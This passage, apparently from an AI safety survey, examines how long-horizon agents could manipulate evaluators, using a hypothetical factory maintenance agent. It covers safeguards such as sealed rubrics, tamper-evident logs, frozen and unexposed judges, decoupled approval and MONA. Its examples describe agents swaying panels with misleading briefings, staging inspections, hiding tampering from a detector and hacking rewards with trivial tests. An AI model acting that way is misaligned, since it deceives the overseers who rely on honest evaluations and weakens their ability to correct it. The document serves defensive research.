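The panel's original views are also harder to establish than the symbol θ₀ implies. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, changed their answers to the same question about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They changed them more often on hard cases. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied more or less at random. No AI system was trying to persuade them, so a few reversed judgments aren't enough for a supervisor to conclude that an agent has influenced a panel member. Putting the same test cases to the panel several times before the agent starts would show how much the panel's answers vary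 without the agent, though two weeks of data are little guide to normal drift over two years.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues show that both long and short horizons can encourage influence, because lengthening the horizon has three separate effects. Researchers had disagreed about which of the two does.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent whose training episodes last a month can't learn a campaign of influence that takes six months. It also gives the gains from influence more time to exceed the initial losses, as they did with Bob from the third step. But the agent's score can then also include later losses from influence, which discourages some influence that a short-sighted agent would choose.

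A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait over ordinary news. Clickbait earns more at once but leaves the user disillusioned and harder to please, so a recommender that looks further ahead chooses news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But longer horizons might also let a recommender learn to build addictive habits, which takes more time.

Lengthening the horizon can also make influence the better policy at first and then the worse one again. In one constructed example, doing nothing scores 1 point per step, while a policy of influence scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence has the higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so tests at a horizon of 5 would not reveal that it ever becomes the better policy.

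In the factory case, a longer delay gives the agent more time to gradually win over the panel, but it also makes it more likely that a machine will break down before the verdict and discredit the reassuring briefings. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast machines fail and how fast panels change their minds.

The horizon an agent is optimizing over may not be obvious. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender can pick each video separately and still end up with a long horizon. If it picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it moves towards the best long-term policy, as long as its predictions are accurate enough. A monthly score that predicts the panel's final verdict could give the factory agent a long horizon in the same way.

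### Teaching and manipulation

Suppose the agent's briefings include vibration readings showing that a skipped service leads to a breakdown 10 percent of the time, not 30. The expected cost of a skip falls to $0.5 million, while the saving is still $1 million. A panel that began by opposing skips would be right to change its mind. Under initial reward, the agent would be penalized for a good decision because the original panel believed something false. Final reward would correctly favor the skip, but it would also favor it if the agent had invented the readings and the panel had believed them.

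One remedy is to keep the panel's original standards and update only its factual beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar objective that rates every step as the evaluator would with correct beliefs. They warn that beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart in people's ratings. Telling them apart is easier in a factory than in most settings, because the panel can state how much a breakdown matters separately from how likely it thinks one is.

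But standards can change for good reasons too. A panel member who learns how close an operator came to losing a hand may give injuries more weight from then on, and few people would call that manipulation. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, presumes that influence is acceptable unless some property makes it wrongful. People can also consent to influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible change from manipulation and stresses that people have preferences about their own preferences and about how these change. A supervisor could therefore ask the panel at the outset what kinds of persuasion it will accept. The panel might accept measurements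 it can check and refuse private conversations between the agent and individual members.

How the panel's opinion changed therefore matters more than the opinion it reached. If the agent teaches the panel, members can still check the evidence, hear objections and stop the briefings. An agent that hides contrary readings, or exploits one member's fear of losing a job, takes away some of that ability. An agent can also do wrong by preventing a change, such as by hiding the near miss so that the panel's standards stay lax. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor forestall legitimate ones.

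L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person nudged judges afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the person's judgment, so he requires their agreement both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his condition to policies with many steps. It protects the panel well against manipulation, but it also blocks teaching whenever the panel would have said no before being taught.

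Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule based on the ratings alone can do better. They describe Diana, who is tired and on the couch, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100. Bob's ratings are the same, but many people would want the system to leave him alone and nudge Diana. An objective that depends only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right, it gets one of them wrong.

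One objection is that the numbers leave out how each person came to change, and that a fuller model would include it. Carroll and colleagues answer that designers can't, in practice, elicit everything relevant from people. Their answer is convincing for social media, where a system can influence users in countless ways, but less so for the factory, where the supervisor needs a rule for one job and can keep a copy of every briefing.

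### Limits on how far the agent may move the panel

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond directly to this work. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, so they try to limit it instead of ruling it out. Their model tracks beliefs separately from preferences, and it lets the agent pursue a person's estimated well-being only through policies that meet certain constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ at every time t:

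d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] ) ≤ δ

Here θ represents only preferences, d measures distance, and δ is the largest gap allowed. A separate budget limits the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Under another constraint, epistemic integrity, the agent must not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences. Reflective endorsement requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when looking back at the end of the period.

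The constraint on factual error handles the vibration readings well because it allows accurate readings but not invented ones. The other two constraints, reflective endorsement and bounded influence, are weaker. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, as final reward does, so bounded influence has to stop the agent from manufacturing the endorsement. But bounded influence compares averages, so an agent that was equally likely to make the panel reckless or overcautious could leave the average unchanged and stay within the limit.

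Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences do harm, as in addiction. For education, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. Their proposal is a sketch, with no experiments or values for the limits. They also overstate the case against ParetoUD when they write that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but in Taylor's case both careers beat inaction, so ParetoUD rejects it.

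### How each choice would judge the maintenance agent

Suppose one service is due each month for twelve months, with the same saving and risk as before. The original panel counts breakdown costs in full, so it values skipping a service at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, in millions of dollars. With reassuring briefings, the agent can persuade the panel to count those costs at half from the fourth month on, which raises the value of skipping to 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. Without the agent, the panel would have become stricter after six months because of an accident at another plant, and would then have valued skipping at −0.8. Every version of the panel values a service done on schedule at zero.

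Under final reward, the agent's best plan is to send the reassuring briefings and skip all twelve services. The panel gives it +3, and the factory loses an expected $6 million. Under real-time reward, the agent does better by carrying out the first three services while it wins the panel over, then skipping the other nine. It scores 2.25, and the factory loses an expected $4.5 million. A supervisor who inspected the machines closely for the first quarter would find nothing wrong. A myopic agent doesn't try to win the panel over, so it services the machines unless something else has already relaxed the panel's standards.

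The twelve skips total −6 under initial reward and 6 × (−0.5) + 6 × (−0.8) = −7.8 under natural shifts reward. Servicing the machines is the best plan under both, but to calculate natural shifts reward, the supervisor needs to know how the panel would have developed on its own. This is one reason to keep an unexposed evaluator. Privileged reward depends on the person chosen. An accountant who counts every dollar equally agrees with the original panel, but an owner who plans to sell the factory before anything breaks values each skip at +1.

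Constrained real-time reward forbids the reassuring briefings, but it also forbids accurate briefings that would change the panel's judgment. If inaction means keeping the existing service schedule, ParetoUD rejects the skipped services because the original panel objects to them. It would still allow the agent to buy the same parts at a lower price, because every version of the panel would approve.

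If the vibration readings are correct and the risk is only 10 percent, each skip gains the factory $0.5 million. Initial reward and ParetoUD still reject the skips, because the original panel's mistaken belief is part of θ₀. The best choice for this job is probably a form of privileged reward that combines the original panel's standards with facts checked by someone other than the agent. This reward gives the twelve skips −6 if the risk is 30 percent and +6 if it is 10 percent. If the panel later wants to revise its standards, people the agent has not briefed can decide whether to accept the revision, as long as the panel wrote down its original standards before the first briefing.

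## Fixing criteria, evaluators and records in advance

The panel can apply its original standards two years later only if people can still establish what they were. By then the agent may have redrafted the safety manual, and panel members may honestly misremember their earlier views. The supervisor can guard against this by keeping criteria, evaluators and records out of the agent's reach from before it starts until the verdict. Such measures can be called escrowed evaluation, because a house buyer's deposit is similarly held in escrow by a third party until the sale goes through. There is no standard protocol of that name, and the evidence comes from short tests of the separate parts.

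The supervisor can secure the criteria, the records, the evaluator, and the reward or authority that a good verdict brings in advance. Securing one of these rarely makes up for neglecting another. For example, a panel that has had no contact with the agent will still misjudge it if the panel's only evidence is a log the agent wrote.

### Sealing the criteria

The panel could simply leave a sealed copy of its rubric with a lawyer. A cryptographic commitment does the same job without requiring anyone to trust the lawyer:

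1. The panel writes its rubric m, which might state that breakdowns count at full cost and that any serious injury rules out approval.
2. It generates a long random string r.
3. It computes c = H(r ‖ m). The symbol ‖ joins two texts, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number.
4. It publishes c somewhere that fixes the date, such as a trusted timestamping service.
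5. At the verdict it reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

Nobody can feasibly find a different rubric and string with the same hash, so the panel can't swap its criteria later. The random string keeps the rubric secret. Without it, an agent that knew everything in the rubric except the weight on savings, a whole-number percentage, could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched.

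The commitment proves that this exact text existed on the date of publication, but not that the panel followed it or that it was sensible. A dishonest panel could publish ten commitments and open the one it likes, so the supervisor should allow only one per verdict. The supervisor should also keep a copy of r and m in case the panel refuses to open the commitment. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes such commitments for evidence about agents' actions and human approvals, and *Hashmarks* (2023) describes a way to test models on sensitive knowledge without disclosing the reference answers.

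A sealed rubric can still be too vague to use. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable if the required records can be obtained and four things are fixed before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the decision rule. "The agent maintained the factory responsibly" fails this test. "A named engineer approved, in advance, every service the agent cancelled in the first year" could pass, once the panel has specified which records will show the cancellations and approvals. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one unapproved cancellation, and supported only if they capture every cancellation and show that each was approved as claimed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

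Criteria fixed in advance can also become outdated. For example, "serviced on time" no longer fits once sensors replace the calendar in deciding when equipment needs service. The panel can seal an amendment procedure with the rubric and report its verdict under both the old and the new version. It has to seal the rubric before the agent has influenced anyone, because sealing it later could produce the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

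### Keeping the checks unpredictable

The agent needs to know its job, but not which machines the inspectors will open. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice as a game between an evaluator and a company that develops models. The evaluator announces how it will sample and score tasks, the company chooses a model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society.

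If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to do well on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the company does best by training for every task it thinks might come up. The evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the distance between the company's beliefs about the test and the tasks' true importance, where B is the largest score difference between two models on any task and the distance runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Secrecy therefore helps little against a company that correctly guesses how narrow the list is.

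Repetition gives the list away. Suppose the company starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, then updates them on k revealed tasks in each of t rounds. If there are |F| tasks in all, the loss satisfies

Δₜ ≤ 4B · kt / (kt + |F|)

If inspectors check 4 of 400 possible items a month and announce which, the fraction reaches 96/496, or 19 percent, after two years. If they check 32 a month, it reaches 66 percent. These figures are upper limits on the loss, not forecasts. Checking fewer items reveals less but makes each score noisier, and the standard deviation with 4 items is nearly three times that with 32.

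The evaluator can recover by using incident reports and audits to find tasks missing from its list, then adding them. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks built from AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their evaluator initially knew only tasks that drew on four of the eight underlying skills. The loss rose and then fell when the evaluator added missing tasks. Otherwise it kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round.

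The game models a developer who learns what the evaluation tests, but not an agent that wins over its evaluators. Applied to the factory, it supports random checks, with the results sealed until the verdict. No results leak during the two years, but the developer of the next agent can train on whatever the panel then reveals.

### Logs that reveal later changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Engineers usually enforce this with a hash chain, in which entry number i, with content eᵢ, carries the hash

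hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ )

Changing entry 40 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But anyone who controls the whole log can change entry 40 and recompute every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of a recent hash held elsewhere. The supervisor could send each day's last hash to an outside auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and browsers use a related method to check website certificates.

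A tamper-evident record is also cheap to keep. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that links records of an agent's actions in a chain and groups them into batches. It hashes the entries of each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one number represents the whole batch. Publishing these numbers on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with batches of 100, and recording added about 48 microseconds per event. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. A factory that trusts its auditor does not need the blockchain, which is worth paying for when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

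Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder protects only the events that reach it, and they explicitly don't promise a complete record. If someone takes over the computer the recorder runs on, its guarantees don't cover anything written afterwards.

### How an intact log can mislead

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain catches errors introduced by the software that writes the record. They made a coding agent's harness omit one of the model's replies from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 more. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls the model had made in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

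Careful reading helped only a little. The researchers changed one place in each of 115 records. The AI reader that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals, while panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 and 10 percent. Comparing each record with a second one, made by logging the traffic between model and harness from outside the harness, worked much better. On one set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed every rule before the records existed, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

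Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent and the team running it could leave a forbidden action out of their records without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can certify that they obeyed the policy, because the evidence can be identical whether or not they did. Records therefore also need a second writer, independent of the agent and its team. Signatures don't solve the problem, since an action that was never recorded can't be signed. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

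Even two complete and honest records can mislead the panel if the agent has arranged the conditions they describe. Suppose the maintenance agent books every inspection for Monday morning, when the machines run cool after sitting idle all weekend. The booking system, the sensors and the inspectors' reports would all be accurate and agree with each other, but the panel would still get the wrong idea of how the machines run later in the week. To avoid this, someone other than the agent has to choose when the inspections happen.

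The panel should also check the state of the world, not only the agent's actions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The record looks routine, and only checking the group's membership reveals an outside address. Some monitors remove the agent's commentary before scoring, but the agent still chose the tool calls that remain. The design in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses a separate evaluator that checks the state of the world instead of relying on the agent's account. In the factory, that means sending an engineer to measure the wear on a bearing.

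### Finding the decisions that matter

Two years of complete records would be too long for a panel to read, so it will probably rely on AI models to find the important decisions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 software cases in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In the first 100, they removed requirements from a task document and asked the models which consequential behaviours in the code the document no longer covered. In the next 100, they changed the code so that it departed from the document but still passed its existing tests. The last 100 were real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done. A model had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

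This last set comes closest to a late verdict, because a person's later reaction determined the right answer. Given the raw session, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of cases. When the researchers organized the same material into linked groups of requests, actions and responses, all eight models improved, to between 37 and 61 percent. For three models, the average fell from 67 percent on the shortest third of the sessions to 42 percent on the longest. These sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a factory agent could produce that much in a day.

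Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a much longer record, from a run in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents used almost 13 million tokens to write a machine-learning paper. Their software puts the agent's activities, its token use and the operator's messages on one timeline, with links back to the original text. Most of the tokens went on writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have had few ideas of its own, or the labelling may have missed ideas that came up during other work.

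Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent, labelled every output five times, and all five labels matched for 82 percent of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this consistency doesn't make the labels correct, and that only independent labels from human experts could show whether they are. They got more informative evidence from outside the record, finding 20 of the paper's 46 references in public registries, compared with 60 of 69 for a human-written paper on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference was invented, however.

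The record should also cover the judging. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision. If the factory panel logs these at every meeting, a later reviewer can see which briefing came before a change in the panel's ratings.

### Freezing an AI evaluator

A frozen evaluator is an AI model whose weights, instructions, tools and settings stay the same from the start of the work to the verdict. Two years of briefings can't change its standards, but they can still affect its judgment if it reads them as evidence. *Gaming the Judge* showed how easily a persuasive account can sway an AI judge. If the agent or its developer can query the frozen model, they can also search for arguments that work on it, so the supervisor has to keep the model private. The supervisor also needs a copy of the weights or a firm promise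 from the provider to keep the model available, because companies retire old models.

A model's owner may not want to reveal the model to someone with a secret test, who may not want to reveal the test either. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that kept both private by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it is running. Both sides check the hash, upload their material in encrypted form and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. The same arrangement could let a frozen judge read a factory's private records without the judge's owner seeing them.

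The parties still had to trust Google a good deal, because it owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the signed hash, and some of its code was closed to inspection. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing costs did. A supervisor who plans to judge an agent in two years should settle the legal agreements at the start.

A frozen judge may also be weaker than the agent by the time of the verdict. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a poor judge can fail, using 400 customer-service runs, 100 clean and 300 with one planted fault each. An 8-billion-parameter model told to check every step flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family, given the same instructions, flagged none of the clean runs. It caught all 200 faults that left the agent's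 final reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required check, but it mostly missed promises the agent had invented in its reply. For three of the four invented promises, it caught one case in 42.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about a current judge. The supervisor can still use the method before freezing a judge, by planting faults in old maintenance records and counting how often the judge flags each faulty record and its clean original. At the verdict, a newer model can judge the same evidence, and people can examine the cases where the two disagree. Retraining the frozen judge would keep it up to date, but training it on the agent's own work could let the agent influence it, which freezing was meant to prevent.

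### Keeping human judges away from the agent

The supervisor can't freeze a human panel, but can keep some judges from all contact with the agent until the verdict. Comparing their ratings with the regular panel's also gives an estimate of how much contact affects ratings.

As an invented example, suppose 20 engineers are available. Ten attend the agent's briefings for two years and ten never meet it. All 20 then rate the same file of evidence out of 10. The exposed group averages 7.8 and the unexposed group 6.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each. The standard error of the difference is

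1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.67

The 1.7-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 points, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

The gap measures the effect of exposure only if the supervisor assigned the engineers at random. If those who already liked the agent volunteered for the briefings, they might have rated it higher anyway. The calculation also treats the ratings as independent. Ten people who spent two years in the same meetings may have adopted one another's views, so their ratings would provide less information than ten independent ones. The supervisor could reduce this problem by briefing them separately.

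Random assignment can't show whether the influence was legitimate, because the exposed engineers may have been charmed or may have learned something true about vibration readings. Giving both groups the same independently checked facts before they rate the work would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap then disappears, the exposed group probably knew something useful. If it remains, the supervisor should ask both groups for their reasons and look for differences in how they weigh savings against safety.

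Unexposed judges have to learn about an unfamiliar factory from a long record, and over two years some will leave or hear about the agent from colleagues. Detecting small effects also requires many judges. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point shift with the same spread of ratings, the supervisor would need about 140 judges in each group. A single factory can't supply that many, but a company with many factories might pool its judges.

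### Decoupled approval

An older proposal leaves the agent able to influence its evaluator but changes which action the evaluator judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that an action can affect the feedback on itself. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor states how much they approve of k, considering its long-term consequences, and training changes only the probability of k.

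With s as the current state and s′ as the state that a leads to, the agent receives

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ is the supervisor's true approval and c is a distortion caused by what the agent did. The method assumes that the distortion raises or lowers the feedback by the same amount whatever the question. Because the agent chose k independently of a, no option gains an advantage on average.

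Suppose the panel's unbiased ratings would be 6 points for candid briefings and 4 for reassuring ones, but a reassuring briefing puts the panel in a good mood that adds 3 points to its next rating. If the agent asks about the briefing it just gave, a candid briefing earns 6 points and a reassuring one earns 4 + 3 = 7, so the agent learns to reassure. Under decoupled approval, the agent asks about a briefing chosen independently of the one it gave. If it gives each kind half the time, the panel is in a good mood half the time, whichever kind the agent asks about. Candid briefings then average 7.5 points and reassuring ones 5.5, so the agent learns to be candid.

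Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was encoded as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. One that worked only for immediate approval of its own actions tampered in 18 percent, and decoupling reduced that to 6 percent. An agent trained on feedback it couldn't touch also had a 6 percent tampering rate, presumably from knocking the blocks by accident. Most of the reduction therefore came from immediate approval rather than decoupling.

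The team also trained a tampering detector that caught every case when tested on an agent already trained to tamper. When they used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to hide its tampering by moving the blocks a little at a time, and ended up tampering in 84 percent of episodes.

Six years later, the assumption about distortion looks like the main obstacle to using decoupled approval on a human panel. Uesato and colleagues thought it too strong for many real settings, because some actions mainly improve the feedback on themselves. Carroll and colleagues later modelled this kind of influence, in which converting Bob raises his rating of conspiracy content and lowers his rating of everything else. If the briefings permanently persuade the factory panel that reassurance is worth 7 points and candour 6, the agent will learn to reassure, whichever action it asks the panel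 about. The decoupled approval experiments also used a simulated supervisor that already knew which actions were good. The method would still protect against a panel that is merely in a generous mood, or software that adds a point to every score.

### Withholding reward and authority

Employers have long held back pay until they can see how a decision turned out. The economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp analyze how long to wait in *Only Time Will Tell* (2021). In their model, an employer can't observe a manager's action but gets better evidence about it over time. A delayed payment is worth less to an impatient manager, so the employer has to promise more. The best payment date balances the better evidence against the added expense.

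As a simplified example, suppose a factory manager saves himself $30,000 worth of trouble by skipping a service. The machine then has a 10 percent chance of breaking within one year, 30 percent within two and 32 percent within three. A serviced machine never breaks. The employer pays a bonus only if nothing has broken by the payment date, and the manager values money 20 percent less for each year he waits. To make skipping unattractive, the bonus has to be $375,000 after one year, about $156,000 after two or about $183,000 after three. Waiting until the second year reduces the bonus needed because the evidence improves considerably. The third year adds too little evidence to make up for the longer delay, so the bonus has to rise again.

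European Union law applies the principle to bankers' bonuses. Article 94 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to defer at least 40 percent of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, and 60 percent of very large bonuses, generally for at least four years. Small banks and small bonuses can be exempt. Banks must also be able to cancel deferred pay (malus) or recover pay already handed over (clawback).

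AI agents differ from bankers in several relevant ways. A banker already wants money when the bank offers a contract, but a promise of reward in two years will not influence a model whose only goal is a good rating this month. A bank can sue a former employee to recover pay, but nothing can be recovered from a retired model. Tying more of the reward to the final verdict also increases the gain from influencing the panel. Banks have the same problem, though a banker who has left no longer briefs the board every month.

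Deferred pay works better for the company that supplies the agent than for the agent itself. The factory can hold back part of the company's fee until the verdict. The company wants the money, will probably outlast several versions of its model, and can be sued. But the company would then also have a reason to win over the panel, so the unexposed judges should avoid its sales staff as well as the agent.

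Withholding authority is easier than withholding reward, because the restriction works whatever the agent wants. The supervisor can let the agent recommend skipping a service but require an engineer to approve it, and lift that requirement only after a good verdict. In the meantime, the factory loses some of the savings from good recommendations. It may also learn little about the agent's judgment, because once an engineer has serviced a machine, nobody can find out whether it would have broken down without the service. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent skip services without approval on a few machines, chosen at random by someone else from those whose breakdown would cost little and injure nobody.

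## Judging actions before their outcomes are known

An engineer who has to approve each skipped service judges the agent's work before its outcome is known. The supervisor can also train the agent on such judgments alone. An overseer (an engineer, a panel or a model) rates each action by how useful it looks, and training ignores what happens later. Feedback then takes days instead of two years, and the agent gains nothing in training by influencing a panel that meets then. But someone has to predict the consequences of every action, and the agent learns to look ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

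### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, proposed this idea in 2014 and called it approval-directed agents. In his example, an agent called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur doesn't try to work out which outcome would be best. If it plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, so it can't use a brilliant move that Hugh would reject.

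Christiano expected such agents to cope better with their designers' mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would interfere with the goal. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly too, but Hugh will probably notice, because Arthur has no reason to hide the problem unless Hugh approves of hiding it.

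The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake, which Christiano illustrates with a bridge that might collapse. In the factory, suppose the engineers can open a machine and tell whether it will survive without its service, but the agent only knows there is a 70% chance that it will. If the engineers give the better option 1 point and the other 0, the agent expects 0.7 points for skipping and 0.3 for servicing, so it skips. If they instead rate each option by the millions of dollars it gains or loses compared with servicing, the agent expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 for skipping and 0 for servicing, so it services the machine.

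### From approval to a training method

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned approval into a way of training language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because the training is short-sighted (myopic) but the approval is based on expected later effects.

| Method | What training maximizes when the agent picks action aᵢ in state sᵢ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ] |
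| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

The immediate reward rᴵ covers what the action achieves immediately. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without observing the action's results, of how much the action improves future prospects. Developers can cut each recorded run into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and use their usual training algorithm.

If the agent skips a service, rᴵ is the 1 million dollars saved and rᴬ is −1.5 million, the expected cost of a breakdown. The total is −0.5 million, so the agent learns to service the machine. Without rᴬ, the approval term, it would skip the service to save the money.

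Ordinary training and MONA can favor different briefings. Suppose the panel gives a candid briefing 6 points and a reassuring one 4, but a reassuring briefing in January raises each of the panel's next eleven monthly ratings by half a point. Without discounting, the reassuring briefing earns 4 + 11 × 0.5 = 9.5 points under ordinary training, so the agent learns to reassure. Under MONA, only the immediate ratings of 4 and 6 count, so the agent learns to be candid.

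### What the agent no longer gains from

Farquhar and colleagues use the path test from *Agent Incentives* to prove a theorem about this difference. Under ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, because a path leads from its action to each of them:

action → resulting state → … → later state → later reward

Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action and don't affect anything that does. So the agent has a control incentive only on the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. For example, if the agent changes the panel's standards in January, its January briefing can't gain any credit from that change in December.

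The theorem assumes that the approval doesn't depend on later events. If the panel watches the whole year before deciding how much it approves of the January briefing, the later states affect the approval, and the incentive returns even if the agent is trained on one step at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward that depends on at least two of its steps, none of which is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to.

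Suppose that in March the maintenance agent raises the vibration level that triggers an alarm, then skips services in June. Skipping services would normally set off alarms, and raising the alarm level saves no money by itself, but doing both produces a year with low costs and few alarms. Ordinary training can reinforce the March change because of the June savings. Under MONA, the change is reinforced only if the engineers approve of it in March. They don't need to foresee the skipped services, because they will rate a change that merely looks pointless lower than useful work.

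MONA doesn't stop an agent from learning to win over its evaluators within a single briefing. If the panel immediately gives the reassuring briefing 7 points and the candid one 6, the agent learns to reassure. The freelancers in the experiment by Wen's team judged single answers, so MONA wouldn't have protected them either. Chatbots trained with RLHF still learn to flatter, even though RLHF is already basically MONA according to Lindner, one of the method's developers. He told his interviewer, Filan, in the June 2025 podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that the two are similar because RLHF typically trains a chatbot on ratings of one response at a time.

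The developers reply that single-step hacks are easier to catch and fix, because the agent has fewer ways to hide a trick in one step and can't first lead the overseer into situations that no human understands. They call this argument pragmatic and recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps. The reply is more convincing for work orders, which an engineer can check against the machine, than for briefings.

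### Experiments with language models

In one experiment, an agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, could influence its own evaluation. It received a programming problem in ordinary language and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, whose score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Both training methods used the same scores, but only ordinary training also rewarded the agent's tests for the program's later score. Since Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

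The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA. Under ordinary training, the measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. In one case, an agent that had to write a program to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

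A trivial test can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. Lindner told Filan that the grader probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this preference realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means the good result depended partly on the grader, because MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests and something else had to make good tests at least as rewarding.

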